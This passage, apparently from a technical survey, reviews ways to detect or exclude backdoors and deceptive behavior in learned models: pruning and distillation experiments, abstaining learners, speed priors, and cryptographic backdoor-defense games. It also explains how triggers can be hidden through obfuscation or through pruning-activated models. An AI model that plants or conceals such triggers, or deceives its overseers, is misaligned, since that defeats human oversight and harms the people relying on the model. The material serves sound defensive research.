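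In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) kept accuracy high by stopping pruning before it did too much damage. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The planted triggers were a particular sentence structure or a writing style, and each made the model classify negative reviews as positive. The table shows how often this happened after further training on clean reviews.

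| Method | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Best of six pruning methods | 31.7% | 28.1% |
| Faster training, no pruning | 33.4% | 28.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 91% in all cases. Pruning reduced the effect of both triggers by about a fifth to a quarter. But changing the weights in larger steps, without removing any, weakened them nearly as much, and the differences between the two methods are within the variation between runs. Making the network smaller may therefore not be what weakened the triggers.

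A pruned network can have a problem that the full one lacks. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that someone can prepare a model that behaves normally until a user prunes it.

Planted triggers may also differ from behavior that arises in ordinary training. Hughes and colleagues are more concerned about behavior that depends on a model's awareness of its situation than about their own triggers. If such behavior uses the same parts of the network as useful abilities, the two may be harder to separate by pruning. Hidden planning could also take much more computation than recognizing a phrase, so these experiments don't show how well a penalty on computation would work against it.

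### Training a smaller network to imitate a larger one

*Distillation* trains a new student network to imitate a teacher network. The student can be smaller, and it starts without any backdoor the teacher has. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing kinds of backdoor do not reliably transfer to students through distillation on clean data.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared two ways of training student models to imitate teachers that refuse almost every request containing a trigger. Some students trained on the teacher's written answers to ordinary requests. Others learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. No student saw a triggered refusal during training. The table shows how often each student refused requests with the trigger.

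| Student | Size compared with teacher | Trained on answers | Matched probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | same | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | smaller | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | same | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | smaller | 0% | 56.5% |

The students trained on written answers inherited almost nothing, even when they were as large as their teachers. In those cases the trigger disappeared because the answers contained too little information about it, not because the student was small. Qiu and colleagues' compression method also trains the student only on text, so a short description of the student could leave out a trigger that the teacher has.

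Among the students that matched probabilities, the smaller ones inherited less. This is some evidence that smaller networks keep less unwanted behavior, but they may just be worse at imitation. When Mansurov and colleagues used teachers trained on a set of difficult science questions, matching probabilities improved the smaller students' scores by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 and 6.6 for the larger ones. The smaller Gemma student also still refused more than half of the requests with the trigger, although it was never trained on an example of the trigger causing a refusal.

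## Ways to exclude a behavior without finding the exact minimum

Pruning and distillation don't reliably remove unwanted behavior, and an exact minimum is often too hard to find. A developer can instead try to make the behavior show up as error during training, let the learner answer only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, penalize computation at every level of the search, or look for the behavior after training. All of these can work even when the hypothesis is larger than the minimum, but they have requirements that a size limit doesn't.

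### Making the behavior count as error

A rare trigger survives training because no message in the sample sets it off. Let p be the probability that a message from D is one on which the trigger causes a mistake. A sample of m messages contains no such message with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). This is at most δ if

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

One such message, correctly labeled, rules out every hypothesis with the trigger, however much slack the learner has. For K possible triggers, each with probability at least p, the union bound adds ln K to ln(1/δ). If nobody can list the triggers, the developer can apply the Occam's razor theorem with ε = p. The theorem then covers every fault more common than p in any filter within the size limit. The table gives the number of examples needed for δ = 0.01.

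| p | One known trigger | 1,000 known triggers | Any fault in a 10,000-bit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 461 | about 1,150 | about 694,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 11.5 million | 6.9 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 11.5 billion | 6.9 trillion |

Raising p usually takes fewer examples than waiting. Suppose half of the training messages come from ordinary mail and half from a collection that developers wrote to provoke bad behavior. If the filter's error on the mixture is at most 0.5%, its error on each half is at most 1%. With the 10,000-bit limit, this takes about 1.4 million examples. That number depends on the collection's share of the training messages, not on how rare provoking messages are in ordinary mail. If the collection makes up only a thousandth of the training messages, keeping the error on it to at most 1% requires an overall error of at most 0.001%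 and about 694 million examples.

A learner that can ask for the label of any message it composes can need even fewer examples, since one well-chosen question can replace billions of random draws. It can look for a message on which two hypotheses that fit the sample disagree. Finding one is easy for conjunctions but NP-hard for circuits. Each answer may also eliminate only one hypothesis. If the candidates are a good circuit and copies of it that each reverse its answer on a different message, the learner may have to ask about every message.

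All of this requires somebody to produce the trigger or find it by chance. The deceptive program that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 defeats the method, because developers can't write a training example containing those factors. Artificial test messages can also be recognizable as tests. A program can then behave well on them and on ordinary mail but still misbehave elsewhere.

### Answering only when the candidates agree

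PAC learning allows mistakes on what Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call "extremely bizarre but low probability examples". They wanted a learner that recognizes such examples and says "I don't know". It must be *reliable*, meaning that it is never wrong when it answers yes or no. A learner that always said "I don't know" would be reliable, so theirs must also be *useful*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it says "I don't know" on at most an ε share of instances.

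The learner keeps all the consistent hypotheses instead of choosing one, and answers only when they all agree. If the target is one of them, every answer the learner gives is correct.

The three-feature filter from the start shows how this tolerates slack. Rule A blocks links from unknown senders, rule B makes an exception for messages with attachments, and a learner with one literal of slack could output either. A learner that keeps both rules gives the correct answer for seven of the eight possible messages. The rules disagree only on a stranger's link with an attachment, so the learner asks whether to block that message instead of delivering it as B would. When it is told to block the message, it permanently eliminates B.

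El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its *coverage*, the share of instances it answers. A classifier that must never be wrong can answer only when all consistent hypotheses agree, because if two disagree about a message, either could be the target. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states the result formally: the best possible coverage is therefore one minus the probability that consistent hypotheses disagree about a message.

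The learner doesn't need to store the whole list. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a way to test whether the hypotheses agree without it. In the simplest version, the learner adds the new message to its sample with the label "block" and looks for a consistent hypothesis, then tries again with "deliver". If both searches succeed, it abstains.

An approximate search can also exclude a behavior. Suppose the target has at most s bits and that, whenever a consistent hypothesis of at most s bits exists, the search finds one of at most A(s) bits. If the search returns a hypothesis longer than A(s) bits when the message is labeled "deliver", then no consistent rule of at most s bits delivers the message, so the target must block it. The approximation never causes a wrong answer here, but it can make the learner abstain more often.

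Limiting those abstentions takes more examples. In Rivest and Sloan's method, K candidates together may disagree with the target on K times as many messages as any one of them. To keep the total below ε, each surviving candidate needs an error below ε/K. For 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, this raises the number of examples sufficient for the guarantee from about 1,150 to about 1.15 million.

Rivest and Sloan kept K manageable for circuits by having a teacher explain the circuit one gate at a time, so the learner needs only a short list of candidates for each gate. In one example, they break the tax rule for who counts as a dependent into seven steps. The learner could then output "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. But this method requires a teacher who already knows the parts of the rule.

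Without a teacher, slack can make the method useless. Suppose the size limit leaves room for the target circuit plus one exception, which takes at most 60 gates when messages have 30 features. Then for every message outside the sample, some candidate differs from the target only on that message. The learner answers only when all candidates give the same output, so it answers only messages it has already seen.

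*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) relates the abstention rate to the *star number* of a class, which measures this problem. The star number is the size of the largest set of instances for which some hypothesis has a separate variant for each instance, differing from it on that instance and on none of the others in the set. A never-wrong learner can guarantee that its abstention rate falls toward zero on every distribution only if the star number is finite. For filters that block everything above some length, the star number is 2. A new message causes disagreement only if its length falls between the longest delivered message and the shortest blocked one. Among t messages, at most two are next to the true threshold, so message number t falls in the gap with probability at most 2/t. Over a million messages, the learner therefore asks at most about 28 questions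 on average. For the circuits with room for an exception, the star number is 2^30, the number of possible messages.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the idea to a learner that imitates a person's actions, where the person may act partly at random and the learner's own actions affect what happens next. The learner weights its models of the person by how well they have predicted so far, and considers every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If one model gives a 70% chance of blocking a message and another gives 40%, the learner blocks it with probability 40%, delivers it with probability 30% and asks with probability 30%.

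If the person would never deliver a certain message and the true model is in the set, the learner will never deliver it on its own. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight, so α has to be much smaller than w. Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability that the learner's actions lead to a disaster when the person's own actions would almost never do so, although that bound shrinks slowly.

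The method was tested on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner had 3^12, or about 531,000, models of the agent. It asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The bound on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking grows roughly as 1/w⁴ when α is a fixed fraction of w. If weights halve with each bit of program length, one more bit in the true model multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues point out that the worst case is again many models that each disagree with the truth at a single time step, because the learner can only eliminate them one by one.

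They also name a main weakness, the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. If the true model is missing, the candidates can all give the same wrong answer. If every candidate filter had the *blue heron* backdoor, the learner would deliver the scammer's message without asking anyone.

### Penalizing computation in the inner search

Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit might run its own search and find a deceptive program. A possible answer is to make that inner search penalize computation too. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

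The penalty on total computation doesn't automatically favor fast programs, because a fast search can find a slow program. Suppose one program for a task has 20 bits and takes a million steps, while another has 40 bits and takes only 100 steps. A search can find the slow program by running every program of up to 20 bits for up to a million steps, which takes about 2 trillion steps in total. To find the fast one, it would have to run every program of up to 40 bits for 100 steps, which takes about 220 trillion. So the penalty favors the search that finds the slow program, unless the circuit can reuse the result more than about 218 million times.

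If the simple programs such a search finds tend to be deceptive, the outer penalty on computation doesn't protect against them. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger adds that a preference for simplicity may have the same problem, since the simplest search procedure may not measure simplicity the way the outer search does.

He also doubts that a strong preference for speed gives good predictions. In many experiments, as networks grow, their errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit its sample, and then fall again. Choosing the smallest network that fits, as a stand-in for the fastest, would pick one at that peak. Penalizing only the number of layers may avoid this, because networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well. He also gives the example of physics, whose basic laws are short to write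 down but extremely slow to simulate. However, evolution favors saving energy, so fast programs may be good models of living things. He concludes that a preference for speed probably improves safety but might reduce performance, and he is skeptical that it would be enough on its own.

Christiano still saw a reason to pursue the approach. Suppose developers have a safe kind of search that penalizes computation and works as well as the unsafe kind. They use it to train a model that makes long-range forecasts, which people have to judge before the outcomes are known. The model could use either an unsafe search or a safe one to find a forecasting program, then output that program's prediction. When the two predictions differ, judges who understand why safe searches are better would trust the one from the safe search more, so their ratings would train the model to search safely.

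This would pass the penalty on through the judges instead of the circuit's size. It requires the safe search to be competitive and the judges to know how the model arrived at its forecast. Christiano thought it was "totally unclear" whether the approach could work recursively like this, but plausible enough to keep investigating.

### Detecting or removing the behavior after learning

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will reveal. A defender may still be able to recognize a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

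1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a clean rule from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second rule from the class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the clean rule on at most an ε share of D.
4. The defender receives either the clean rule with a random instance or the altered rule with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger and both rules could swap the clean rule and the altered one, and the defender could not tell them apart.

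A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, but not otherwise. To win, the defender labels random instances with the suspect rule, trains a new predictor on them, and repeats this many times with fresh instances. If most of the predictors disagree with the suspect rule about the instance being checked, the defender flags it.

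For example, let d be 100 and ε be one in a million. Each predictor trains on 200,000 instances, and the probability that the two rules differ on any of them is at most 20%. If they differ on none, the predictor learns only from the clean rule's labels, and the best known method for this has an error of at most 0.05%. With 2,000 predictors voting, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

The 1/d limit comes from classes that contain a rule for every possible labeling of some d instances. If D is spread evenly over those instances, changing one label affects a 1/d share of D and gives another ordinary rule in the class, so the defender can't tell that anything was changed.

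Replacing the exhaustive method with an efficient PAC learner makes the defense efficient too, as long as ε is small enough. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues also found classes that are defendable but not efficiently learnable, though only contrived ones. In one, the rules are random functions that differ from each other on about half of all instances, so the attacker has no nearly identical rule to switch to.

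Decision trees are a more natural case in which defense is at least much *faster* than learning. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When all instances are equally likely, the defender can flag any instance that reaches a very deep leaf. With 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of instances reach a leaf at depth 20 or more. Suppose the altered tree differs from the clean one on at most one instance in 2^40. The trigger reaches a leaf in each tree, and the two leaves have different labels, so the trees differ on every instance that reaches both. If the leaves' depths added up to less than 40, more than one instance in 2^40 would reach both. At least one of the leaves must therefore have a depth of 20 or more. It is almost certainly the one in the altered tree, because a random trigger rarely reaches such a deep leaf in the clean tree.

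This defense examines how the tree reaches its answer and requires no learning. Similar defenses for other classes may be harder to design. For example, Christiano and colleagues give a formula with an exception for a single instance, written so that every gate receives every pattern of inputs fairly often. Looking for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the exception.

For circuits in general, efficient defense is impossible if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that if two circuits have the same size and behavior, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. The proof uses a function whose labels look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker modifies the key so that it works everywhere except on the trigger, writes the wrong label for the trigger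 into the circuit, and scrambles the result. The defender can't tell that the label is wrong, because both labels look equally plausible without the original key. Hiding a trigger this way takes extra gates, and slack in circuit size leaves room for them.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied backdoors as a model of deceptive behavior. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that the condition on ε is reasonable for deceptive behavior. The VC dimension d of a network is roughly its number of weights. If the training set is about that size, deceptive behavior much more common than 1/d would show up in training, and training would remove it.

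The random trigger is less realistic because a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training new predictors might also produce the same deception again. ARC is therefore more hopeful about defenses that examine how a model reaches its answers, and about using records of training. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had seen the original key could easily recognize the trigger.

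*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a case where the trigger can't be hidden this way. If information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of the examples, the training procedure must be able to learn which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can learn this too by running the same procedure. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model through the labels. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which is also the difficulty with making the triggered behavior count as error.

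A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. Each of the three calculations has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the defender doesn't ask the program to add x and y directly.

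Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other structured functions. Their methods work even if the attacker chooses the trigger, but the defender has to know what kind of structure the correct labels have. They also prove that no such method can work for every distribution. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for something like a mail filter have a suitable structure.

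Practical detectors rely on weaker evidence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that uses a set of trusted examples. Its performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of those examples contain the trigger. The method takes a lot of compute, so a monitor that takes less would first select suspicious inputs for it to check.

| Approach | What it assumes | When it fails |
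|---|---|---|
| Make the behavior count as error | Someone can produce and correctly label inputs that set it off | Developers can't find or imitate the trigger |
| Answer only when candidates agree | The target is a candidate, and someone can answer questions | All candidates share a fault, or exceptions make them disagree about everything new |
| Penalize computation | The behavior takes extra computation, and any inner search applies the same penalty | A fast inner search finds a simple but deceptive program |
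| Detect triggers by retraining and voting | The trigger is random, and the behavior affects far less than a 1/d share of inputs | The system chooses its own trigger, or efficient learning is impossible |
| Remove the behavior without detecting it | The correct answers have a known, suitable structure | The task has no such structure |
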